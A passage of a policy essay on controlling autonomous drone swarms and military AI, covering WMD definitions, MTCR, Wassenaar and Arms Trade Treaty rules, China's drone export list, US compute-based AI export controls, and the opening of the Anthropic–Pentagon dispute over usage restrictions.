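Adding swarms could dilute a term that is already vague. A survey by Seth Carus, which Kallenborn cites, found 20 definitions of weapons of mass destruction in use in the US government alone. Some critics would abandon the term because it groups nuclear bombs with much less destructive weapons, and they say its use exaggerated the threat from Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

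Kallenborn replies that the usual alternatives only list types of weapon, such as "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear". These lists are clear, but they give no reason to add or exclude anything new. He also doubts that the broader label is what alarms the public. In a 2012 Washington Post poll, 17 per cent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, rising to 63 per cent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. The question named only chemical weapons. The poll is reasonable evidence that naming a specific weapon can strongly affect public opinion, so it also suggests that a treaty on autonomous swarms might not need the broader label.

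Kallenborn notes that all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while China, Russia and the United States have not joined the treaty banning landmines. He sees this as a reason to class swarms as weapons of mass destruction. But the successful treaties name particular weapons, and none relies on the 1948 definition. Governments also have not given up drones the way they gave up poison gas.

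### What inspectors could count

Kallenborn's proposal would require inspectors to distinguish an autonomous swarm from one whose operator chooses the targets, and he acknowledges that the difference is mainly in the code. He suggests using the number of armed drones as a substitute, because larger swarms need more autonomy. That might work for a swarm in flight but not for drones in a warehouse, because Ukraine's drone orders for 2024 alone could form about 2,000 swarms of the size in his rule of thumb, even though most of those drones were built for individual pilots.

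Investigators could also examine drones that defenders had shot down. A large attack would leave more wreckage than a single strike, and so a better chance of finding intact software. The captured V2Us show how much this method can reveal, but it works only after an attack. Kallenborn's article for the Modern War Institute suggests preventive measures, including controls that require operators to identify themselves and firing authorisations kept separate from the network. States could show each other how these measures worked, though a government could probably remove them in wartime.

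He would also control the software that lets drones collaborate, particularly to keep it from armed groups, by expanding Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004. That resolution requires states to stop such groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Software is the right thing to regulate because it turns a stock of drones into a swarm. But a rule covering all collaboration software could also reach programs that plan supply flights like those in Ukraine. A better rule would cover only the combination of drone-to-drone coordination and autonomous target selection, since supply flights do not need to select targets.

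## Missile export rules applied to drones

Keeping swarm software away from armed groups would be a task for export controls, which have covered drones since 1987. That year, the United States and six other countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement that now has 35 partners. They follow common rules when they export missiles, drones and their parts. Since 2020 the United States has twice changed how it applies the regime's definition to large drones, but the definition itself has not changed.

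### 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres

The MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) divides controlled items into two categories. Category I includes every complete unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The regime chose these thresholds with nuclear weapons in mind. A country's first warhead was likely to weigh about half a tonne, and 300 km was roughly the distance that mattered in the smaller regional conflicts.

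According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), partners should apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I items, whatever the buyer wants them for, and approve them only on "rare occasions". They must not export factories for such items. Governments have more freedom to approve sales of Category II items, which include other drones that can fly 300 km, whatever their payload.

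Schoernig and Sauer explain that the regime's founders included drones because they expected drones to deliver weapons of mass destruction, not to become cheap platforms for ordinary munitions. The regime does not cover crewed aircraft, so the sale of an F-16 falls outside the rules even though the jet can carry a nuclear bomb much farther than 300 km. The large drones that American companies later built for surveillance and air strikes exceeded both thresholds, so their export faced the same presumption of denial as the export of a cruise missile.

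The Annex includes rules against some ways of evading the range and payload thresholds. It measures range one way, on full tanks, and disregards limits imposed by a data link or operating restrictions. A drone with fuel for 1,000 km therefore counts as having a range of 1,000 km, even if its radio works for only 200 km. Governments must also consider whether a buyer could trade range for payload. For example, a drone advertised as carrying 450 kg for 600 km might carry 500 kg for 300 km with less fuel on board.

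### The American reinterpretations of 2020 and 2025

For years the United States sold its most advanced large drones only to close allies. China, which is not a partner but agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, sold its own models widely, and Türkiye built a drone industry after failing to obtain American aircraft. Starting in 2017, the United States asked the other partners to relax the rule. The Congressional Research Service describes a March 2018 proposal that would have moved some drones below a certain speed into Category II. The proposal included a method for measuring speed and a definition of "cruise missile", neither of which is in the Annex.

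In July 2020 the first Trump administration unilaterally decided to use its "national discretion" to treat selected Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II (Ortagus 2020, *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*). The Reaper and the Global Hawk are both slower than that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*.

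The change affected only how officials reviewed licence applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *UAV Policy Update* explains that these drones kept their classification and still needed a licence for every destination except Canada. Officials dropped the presumption of denial and would instead consider case by case whether an export might support weapons of mass destruction or military activities contrary to US security.

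Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, defended the policy in a speech published by New Paradigms Forum as *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*. He said the threshold dated from the 1980s and "has not held up well". A companion paper from the same publisher, *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, argued that many drones met the definition but did not pose the nuclear delivery threat the regime was meant to prevent.

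The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy. On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The quoted policy refers to unmanned aircraft in general and does not repeat the 2020 speed limit. According to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025), the department wanted to make deliveries more predictable and American companies more competitive. An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States should be the leading drone supplier instead of leaving the market to Türkiye and China. Reuters reported that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

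Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could later justify relaxing it for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, since armies increasingly use those in ordinary wars too. Others worry that a buyer could convert a large drone into a cruise missile or use it to spread chemical or biological agents. The Congressional Research Service notes that RAND, in studies from 2014 and 2018, played down the risk of drones spreading such agents, and that it is unclear whether any country is trying to turn imported drones into cruise missiles.

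Ford's argument is convincing for a nuclear-armed Reaper, which would be slow and easy to shoot down. A country that can buy F-16s already has a better way to deliver a bomb. But speed matters less for chemical and biological weapons, since crop-spraying aircraft also fly slowly. The commercial argument does not answer Van Diepen, because a government could make the same argument about missiles if rivals were selling them.

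Under the guidelines, governments should still apply a strong presumption of denial if they judge that a buyer intends to use any listed item to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Suppliers must also obtain assurances about end use and resale. The old presumption for drones was crude, but foreign governments could predict the result. After the 2025 change, one of its supporters, writing for the Washington Institute (2025), acknowledged that it was not yet clear which drones Washington would export and to whom.

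The MTCR's own list has changed much less. Its 2024 update altered only a technical note on iron alloys, according to NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation. In September 2026 the EU updated its export list to match decisions by three regimes other than the MTCR, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The United States has continued to ease its separate controls on commercial drones. From January 2026, exporters could send models that fly for less than an hour to most Wassenaar states without a licence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Eased on Civil Drones*.

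### Three drones under the rule

The Reaper figures below come from the US Air Force, and the Mavic figures come from its manufacturer. The figures for the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia also builds, are published estimates.

| Drone | Load | Range | Result under the MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper, surveillance and strike | About 1,700 kg | About 1,850 km | Category I |
| Shahed-136, one-way attack | Warhead of about 50 kg | From about 1,000 to 2,500 km | Category II |
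| DJI Mavic 3, small quadcopter | No rated payload; the drone weighs about 0.9 kg | 30 km | Not listed |

The Reaper exceeds both thresholds several times over. It cruises at about 370 km/h, so the American policy of 2020 already allowed officials to review it case by case. Estimates of the Shahed's range vary widely, but even the lowest is far above 300 km. Its small warhead keeps it out of Category I, although Russia has used Shaheds in very large numbers against Ukrainian cities. Iran, which developed the Shahed, is not a partner in the regime. The Mavic is below every threshold, but soldiers in Ukraine have used drones of this kind to drop grenades.

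None of these results would change if the drone selected its own targets. The Russian V2U is too small and short-ranged for the regime to cover, although its later version is among the drones most likely to have attacked without an operator. The Reaper is in the most restricted category, although its crew normally decides on each shot from the ground. Ignoring who selects the target makes sense for a regime about nuclear delivery, since a nuclear warhead is equally destructive either way, but it makes the regime a poor basis for controlling autonomous weapons.

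The word "autonomous" appears in one entry, for shorter-range drones with tanks that can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. To be covered, a drone must either fly and navigate autonomously or be able to fly under a person's control beyond direct sight. The entry therefore treats autonomous and remotely controlled drones alike, and "autonomous" refers only to flying and navigating.

A better precedent is the Category I entry for software "specially designed or modified" to turn a crewed aircraft into an unmanned one that meets the threshold. The regime covers the aircraft only after the software has made it unmanned. An entry for autonomous weapons could similarly control the software that takes a decision away from a person.

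### The Wassenaar lists, the UN Register and the Arms Trade Treaty

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers more drones than the MTCR because it deals with conventional arms. Its members use a munitions list to control military equipment and a dual-use list to control civilian goods with military uses. Global Affairs Canada, whose national list follows the same headings, controls drones "specially designed or modified for military use". Category 9 of the dual-use list covers related technology and civil drones, with the drone controls based mainly on how long the aircraft can fly.

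A maker that adds target-selection software to a small quadcopter may bring it under the military list by modifying it for military use. Whether it does depends on the software's actual or stated purpose. A program that finds people from the air might be sold for mountain rescue, and neither list has a separate test for choosing targets.

Adding one would be difficult because Wassenaar decisions require consensus, and both Russia and Ukraine are members. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions new or clearer entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but none on drones or autonomy. The members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. They can evidently still agree on technical changes. Their next plenary is due in December 2026.

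Governments voluntarily report their arms transfers to the UN Register of Conventional Arms each year. The Register's combat aircraft category has a separate entry for unmanned aircraft designed, equipped or modified to engage targets with weapons, with no minimum payload. This entry covers an armed Reaper but not an unarmed Global Hawk, even though the Global Hawk is in Category I of the MTCR. A Shahed fits better in the Register's missile category, which covers ranges of 25 km or more.

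The Register counts weapons that cross a border. If a country buys 50 piloted drones and the manufacturer later sends an update that lets them select targets, there is no new delivery to report. The original entry also would not show whether the drones could already select targets when they arrived.

The Arms Trade Treaty is legally binding and had 118 parties in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026). It covers eight categories of conventional arms, including combat aircraft, attack helicopters and missiles. For most of them, national definitions must cover at least what the UN Register of Conventional Arms described when the treaty entered into force in 2014. The Register had no separate entry for armed drones then, but its description of combat aircraft did not require a pilot on board. The parties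 therefore have good reason to treat an armed Reaper drone as covered.

Article 4 of the treaty extends its export rules to parts and components exported in a form that provides the capability to assemble one of the listed weapons. This wording fits a crate containing wings, an engine and a guidance unit, but it fits a software update poorly because the buyer has already assembled the drone. A government could argue that the update is a component of an autonomous weapon, but the treaty's categories do not distinguish autonomous weapons from piloted ones. The parties could more simply agree that software counts as a component if it enables a covered weapon to select targets.

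The Arms Trade Treaty's idea of threat is closer than the MTCR's to the concern about autonomous weapons. Parties must refuse an export if they know that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, they must assess the risk of serious violations of international humanitarian law, and an exporter could include in that assessment how well a drone's software recognises civilians. But Schoernig and Sauer list the United States, Türkiye and Israel as having signed the treaty without joining it, and Russia and Iran as having done neither, so it does not fully bind several of the main drone suppliers.

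### Numbers for autonomy in China's export list

China has come closer than any of these agreements to adding autonomy to a control list. Its new drone controls, published on 19 October 2026 in the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号 公布优化调整无人机相关物项出口管制措施的决定* (2026), have been in force since 18 November. They require licences for software specially designed to develop, produce or use listed drones, and for related technology, including swarm control, autonomous navigation and collision avoidance. They also cover radio equipment for some listed drones if one station can control more than ten aircraft.

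These controls depend on what the aircraft can do. The main entry covers drones that can fly beyond an operator's natural sight for at least three hours. It also covers those that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours if they pass the 46.3 km/h gust test, which the United States dropped in August. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) describes a simpler procedure for this second group, in which exporters file information before each shipment. DJI advertises a flight time of 46 minutes for the Mavic 3 but rates it for winds of only about 43 km/h, so on those figures it would fail the test by about 3 km/h. Swarm software written only for such a drone would probably also fall outside the related software control.

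One entry does attach numbers to autonomy. It concerns technology that lets people and software jointly control unmanned land vehicles where communications are poor. The technology needs a licence if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it compresses the meaning of images by at least 75 per cent;
- it reconstructs a single image frame within 150 milliseconds;
- software on the vehicle correctly interprets at least 70 per cent of task sequences;
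- it responds to ordinary language within one second;
- it completes at least 95 per cent of tasks in unknown environments.

The notice shows that governments can write numerical parameters for such software, but it is less clear that they can measure them. The notice specifies the conditions for measuring endurance, but not which tasks or unknown environments count towards the 95 per cent. The same software could score 97 per cent in an open field and 60 per cent in a ruined town.

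A minimum success rate would also be the wrong test for autonomous weapons. It suits a government that wants to keep its best technology from rivals. But a drone that recognises tanks correctly 70 per cent of the time would not be covered by a 95 per cent threshold, though it may be more dangerous to civilians than one that meets it.

### A possible entry for target-selection software

An entry based on function would avoid that problem. It could cover software designed or modified to choose an individual target from sensor data and direct a weapon at it without an operator choosing the target. The entry should name the trained model as well as the program that runs it, because exporters could otherwise argue that a file of numbers is not software. Controls on the weights of large general-purpose models raise separate issues.

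The choice of wording matters as much here as it did in the UN talks. Under the MTCR Annex, equipment is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. A company could escape that definition by adding another function, such as counting deer. "Capable of" covers anything suitable for the purpose, even if nobody has adapted it, so it would include a lot of ordinary vision code. "Designed or modified" is the best of the three for this entry because it requires properties that make the item fit for a particular application but allows it to have other uses.

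Applied to five kinds of program, the entry would give these results:

| Program | Chooses an individual target? | Directs a weapon at it? | Needs a licence under this entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera navigation for a delivery drone without GPS | No | No | No |
| Public model that labels vehicles in pictures | No | No | No |
| Mode that makes a camera drone follow its owner | No | No | No |
| Guidance to a target that an operator has locked on to | No | Yes | No |
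| Software that searches an area and attacks what it recognises | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows keep civilian code free of controls by requiring both a connection to a weapon and a choice of target. The fourth row, which excludes software that follows a locked-on tank, is harder to defend because that software already contains much of what a drone needs to attack a tank by itself. But including it would extend controls to most of the AI guidance now used in Ukraine, and other lists can control it as part of a military drone.

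Exporters could try to sell the software with target selection switched off. Officials could address this by applying the MTCR's method for measuring range and classifying the program by everything it can do, whatever its settings or operating restrictions. The Annex also lets suppliers send bug fixes for exported items without a new licence, provided the fixes do not otherwise enhance the item's capability or performance. An update that adds target selection would not meet that condition.

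The entry should go into Wassenaar's lists, which already cover conventional weapons of every size, rather than the MTCR's Category I. Under the MTCR Annex, a system that contains a Category I item generally becomes Category I itself, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. Software is easy to duplicate, so a quadcopter containing it and weighing less than a kilogram could face the same presumption of denial as a ballistic missile.

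Even a well-drafted entry would not stop buyers from combining unrestricted parts. The V2U's image-recognition program and the autopilot used in Operation Spiderweb were both reportedly available to the public. The MTCR exempts general-purpose software that is publicly available, and requiring a licence for code that anyone can download would achieve little. A competent programmer could connect such programs to a warhead without importing anything the entry covers.

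Persi Paoli and colleagues considered export controls on algorithms hard to enforce and suggested controlling specific applications instead. The entry above covers a specific application, but customs officers still could not see a file sent over the internet. China's notice requires exporters to declare goods whose parameters are close to the limits, and customs may hold a shipment while it questions the figures. A licensing office would have to test a copy of the software or rely on the company's description, and it would find most violations only through audits, informers or captured weapons.

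Such an entry would therefore work best against companies that sell finished weapons. STM, which makes the Kargu, is easy to identify and has an export business to lose. Governments could add a catch-all rule like the MTCR's, which requires a licence for an unlisted item once officials have told the exporter that the buyer may intend it for a forbidden use. They could also adapt the MTCR's rule for items that might help deliver weapons of mass destruction, which requires buyers to promise not to modify the items without the supplier's consent. A country that bought piloted drones would then need permission before modifying them to attack without an operator's approval.

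## United States export controls on AI chips and models

An export entry for target-selection software would classify a program by what it does. In January 2025, the United States tried classifying large general-purpose models by a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to any country. Its threshold was 10^26 training operations.

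### What the framework controlled

The framework also extended existing controls on advanced chips worldwide. These controls use "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was 1,600 or more and its performance per unit of area was high enough. Companies from 18 places, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy these chips without a licence. Most other countries received quotas, and the strict rules for China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed in place.

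Officials would normally refuse to license exports of model weights, though companies from the United States and the 18 favoured places could use an exception if they met security conditions. The control also applied to weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. It did not stop anyone from using a model online, and it exempted all models with public weights.

The reasons for the controls were partly military. When the Bureau first restricted chip sales to China in 2022, it expected foreign armed forces to use advanced AI to make faster and more accurate decisions, to plan and manage logistics, and to run autonomous systems for jamming and radar. In the framework, the Bureau added that better models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support cyberattacks. It treated weights as especially sensitive because a terrorist group that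 obtained them could keep the model's abilities permanently.

The threshold does not refer to any of these uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures when they became available. It chose 10^26 operations because its experts expected models trained with that much compute to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Models trained with less were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would have achieved little.

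On 13 May 2025, two days before most requirements of the Biden administration's framework were due to take effect, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb estimates the training operations for a large language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process, and about four more per parameter to calculate how to correct the model.

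This formula does not suit image-recognition networks, which reuse each parameter many times across an image. Developers often publish the number of operations per image instead. Russia's V2U drone reportedly uses a program called YOLOv5. The company Ultralytics lists about 206 billion operations per image for YOLOv5x, the largest version for standard 640-pixel images. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per image, and Ultralytics trained the model with 300 passes through about 118,000 images.

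| Model | Calculation | Training operations | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented large language model | 6 × 1 trillion parameters × 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| YOLOv5x | 3 × 206 billion operations × 118,000 images × 300 passes | 2.2 × 10^19 | No |

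The DeepSeek figure counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token, out of 671 billion in total.

YOLOv5x would need more than four million times as much training computation to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A gaming graphics card that sustained 10 trillion operations per second could train the model in about 25 days. The V2U's developers presumably used different images, and perhaps a smaller version of the model, but even a hundred times as many images would leave the total far below the threshold.

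The framework also let developers train a published model further, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations, without bringing it under the control. A defence contractor could therefore have retrained a public language model on military data, with about 900,000 times the computation used to train YOLOv5x, and exported the weights without a licence under this entry.

### From model weights to rented chips

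After May 2025, some companies seem to have been unsure which older chip rules still applied. Since 2023, suppliers had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Quartz (2026) described concerns that some of these subsidiaries, in countries such as Malaysia, had bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a licence. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the requirement predated the framework and remained in force.

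Meanwhile, the administration relaxed the rules on direct sales to China. In January 2026 it replaced its presumption of denial for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the supplier shipped for use in the United States. It also required the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

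Remote access matters because a company can train a model on chips it does not own. A Chinese developer can rent processors in a Malaysian data centre and send its data there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

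Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and facilities that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted. American companies there are exempt if they file monthly reports.

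Twelve million TPP equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold, or about 760 H200s. Running 16-bit operations at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, a data centre of this size would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. It could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months and perform the operations needed to train YOLOv5x in little more than a minute. The limit is therefore low enough to hinder serious language-model development, but it does not constrain the development of a drone's target-recognition program.

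The new rule defines the threat mainly by who the customer is. A Chinese company designing medicines needs the same licensed access as one working for the army. The exemption for recommendation systems is based on purpose, somewhat like a permitted use under the general purpose criterion, but a data centre would have to know what its customers were running to apply it. A customer could also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. Splitting it up this way would make it harder to train one very large model, but would not hinder training many small ones.

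The same rule formally removed most of the 2025 framework, including the entry for model weights. American export controls still use computing power to classify chips and data centres, but the 10^26 threshold for weights no longer exists.

### The argument that compute is a mirage

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) use the title phrase for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computation used to build it, so that restricting computation is enough to prevent misuse. They argue that American policy has made this mistake.

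They trace this belief to research showing that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computation. Computation was the easiest of these for governments to control, because advanced chips are physical goods made by a small number of companies. Officials first treated chips as a bottleneck for advanced research, then began to treat computation as a measure of weapons risk. President Biden's executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations before the framework did.

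Gupta and Reddie argue first that this approach leaves other routes to military AI open. They report that Ukraine uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers. These computers are roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200, which would put them at about 1,100 TPP, below even the lower chip threshold of 1,600. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Chinese companies have also trained leading language models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules.

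The second problem is political. No rule defined the military harm it was meant to prevent, so the government could relax a rule without showing that the harm had become less likely. The Commerce Department justified dropping the framework by citing its burden on industry and diplomacy. Later in 2025, the administration approved H200 sales to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. The government had changed its view of the commercial and diplomatic trade-offs, though the chips were no less useful to an army.

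Gupta and Reddie also object that compute limits favour rich countries and large companies. Quotas can hold back developers in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia, while the limits do not cover small surveillance programs that police can use against people there.

Gupta and Reddie's criticism is convincing for target recognition, as the figures for YOLOv5x show. It is weaker for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where much of the concern is about general-purpose models whose abilities tend to grow with compute. The Bureau also presented compute as a proxy for performance, and its earlier chip controls covered even small sales to China because it thought an army could use the chips. Gupta and Reddie claim only that compute is an unstable substitute for defining and testing weaponization, not that it is irrelevant.

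### Defining weaponization by intent, capability and effect

The proposed definition covers the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or "materially facilitate such effects".

The intent test covers someone who deliberately uses an ordinary system to cause harm. The capability test covers a system that can design a new pathogen or produce working attacks on previously unknown software flaws, whatever its developer intended. Meeting either test is enough, so a developer could not escape the definition by describing a weapon as research.

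"Digital harm" includes destroying data or disabling infrastructure. "Psychological harm" includes propaganda and faked videos on a scale designed to incite violence or disrupt civic life. An "asymmetric advantage" lets a smaller force neutralise a larger one, for example by using cheap drones to destroy expensive ships. Gupta and Reddie count intelligence analysis and logistics as asymmetric advantages if they could plausibly change the outcome of a war.

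A system "materially facilitates" harm if it greatly reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. The system must pose this danger immediately or after modifications that take few resources. A crop-monitoring model would not qualify if it needed substantial retraining to find military targets.

Gupta and Reddie base this approach on IHL, which judges means and methods of warfare by their effects and foreseeable use. Unlike paragraph 25, their definition would cover Lavender and Maven, because it includes software that only facilitates an attack. But IHL has separate rules for weapons and for conduct, and a licensing office has to decide on each export before anyone has used it.

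### Could a licensing officer apply it?

Officers already assess intent to some extent by asking who will use an item and for what. If intelligence showed that a buyer planned to put a camera program on attack drones, an officer could apply the first test without new tools. Capability is harder to judge from an application form. The table applies the definition to four possible exports.

| Export | Result under the definition | What the officer would have to establish |
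|---|---|---|
| Model trained to find radars on destroyers | Covered | How well it works on realistic images |
| Crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining to find military targets | Not covered | How much work the conversion would take |
| General language model that can attack unknown software flaws | Covered | Whether its attacks work in practice |
| Planner for military supply routes | Covered if it gives an asymmetric advantage | Whether it could change the outcome of a war |

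The crop-monitoring case is less clear than Gupta and Reddie suggest. If a gaming card can train a complete image-recognition model in 25 days, even substantial retraining may take little computing power. Labelled pictures of military targets would probably be harder to obtain, so an officer would learn more by asking what data the buyer had.

The definition could either include or exclude the language model. The definition's capability test disregards the developer's intentions, but Gupta and Reddie also say that a large model in benign use can fall outside the definition if there is no credible misuse scenario. Critics of the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software pointed out that defenders also need to be able to find flaws. No officer could reliably predict whether a supply planner would change the outcome of a war.

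Gupta and Reddie want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to design tests for dangerous tasks and run them in a secure national research facility, so that officers do not have to work from the definition alone. Each test would specify the data, the performance measure, the operating conditions and the hardware. A target recognition test could measure how many targets a model finds, and how often it is wrong, when the camera image is poor. Chip makers would have to provide hardware for testing, and owners of large datasets would provide samples. The Commerce Department would use the results to update its export thresholds.

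An officer could compare a test score with a published limit, much as officers now do with a drone's endurance. Publishing the test conditions would avoid the problem with China's new export list, which refers to tasks without specifying them. The definition is therefore useful for writing control lists but too broad for applying them.

A company could submit a weakened version of its model for testing, or change the model after the test. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers may optimise for benchmarks and that centralised testing could become a bottleneck. A single laboratory would struggle to retest drone software that changes every few weeks.

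### What compute thresholds do well

A compute threshold can apply before a model exists. Before training an advanced model, developers decide how many operations to use, so a government can require tests and security measures in advance. A performance test of the finished model happens only after the weights exist and could be stolen.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. The Bureau estimated that producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. That many chips need a large building and a great deal of electricity, which other governments have a better chance of noticing than a handful of processors. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, objects that graphics processors are already widespread and relatively easy to conceal, and considers reliable verification of AI agreements nearly impossible.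 The point about concealment applies to the few processors needed to train a drone's image-recognition program, but less to the training of an advanced model.

Ferguson also gives a military reason to monitor computing power. He expects AI models in large data centres to control very large drone forces, in which case access to those data centres would be part of an army's strength. But he also expects cheap chips to put powerful AI inside every drone, which would make jamming less effective. Limits on data centres would do much less to constrain those drones.

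The link between compute and general ability changes as methods improve. The Bureau claimed a general consensus on the link only for "a fixed model architecture". A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss increasingly capable models as developers learn to do more with the same number of operations.

A compute threshold would work better as a trigger for testing than as a definition of a weapon. A government could require tests for dangerous abilities on every general-purpose model trained with more than a set number of operations, then base any export restriction on the results. Target-selection software would still need its own entry on the control list, with no minimum size.

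### Open weights and distillation

Non-proliferation is difficult for open-weight models because anyone can download, run and modify them. A company that keeps its weights private can suspend a dangerous user or add safeguards later. Once a company publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and users can more easily remove the model's original safeguards.

The Bureau had good reasons for exempting open-weight models in 2025. Publication lets small research groups study safety, helps companies build specialised products such as translation tools, and lets outsiders look for risks. At the time, the Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It planned to monitor the risks and reconsider if they grew. But a later restriction could apply only to new releases, because people would still have copies of the models already published.

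The framework's threshold for closed models also rose as open models improved. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. This made sense because a thief would have little reason to steal a model worse than a free one. But a Chinese company could therefore loosen American controls by publishing a better open model.

Testing a model before its weights are published would be more useful than requiring an export licence afterwards. A testing requirement would bind only developers within the testing government's jurisdiction, so other countries would have to adopt similar rules. A treaty limiting who may possess the weights would have almost no effect on a model that anyone had already downloaded.

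Distillation creates a different gap. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a smaller model, called the student, on the answers. The student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities without the developer obtaining the teacher's weights. By the formula, training a student with 30 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of answers takes 1.8 × 10^23 operations, about 0.2 per cent of the framework's threshold.

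The framework would have done little to prevent this because it did not restrict online access to models. Its count of training operations also excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data". A developer could have argued that this exclusion covered the operations the teacher model used to produce the answers, and the teacher's own training would not have counted towards the student's total either.

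Distillation has limits, since a student often lacks its teacher's full range of abilities and a company may notice a customer collecting answers on this scale. Adding the teacher's training operations to the student's total would be impractical because a regulator may be unable to prove which teacher the developer used. A performance test would work better because it measures what the student can do, wherever its training data came from.

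## Anthropic, the Pentagon and privately run military AI

Export controls on American AI companies address the risk that a foreign army might misuse their technology. In February 2026, however, the US government declared Anthropic, one of its own suppliers, a security risk because the company had limited how the American armed forces could use its technology. Anthropic's model Claude was then part of the Maven system. The dispute was about who controls a military system built by a private company, a question that treaties between states have seldom had to cover.

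### From a contract clause to a blacklist

The fullest public account is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits applied, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

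In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

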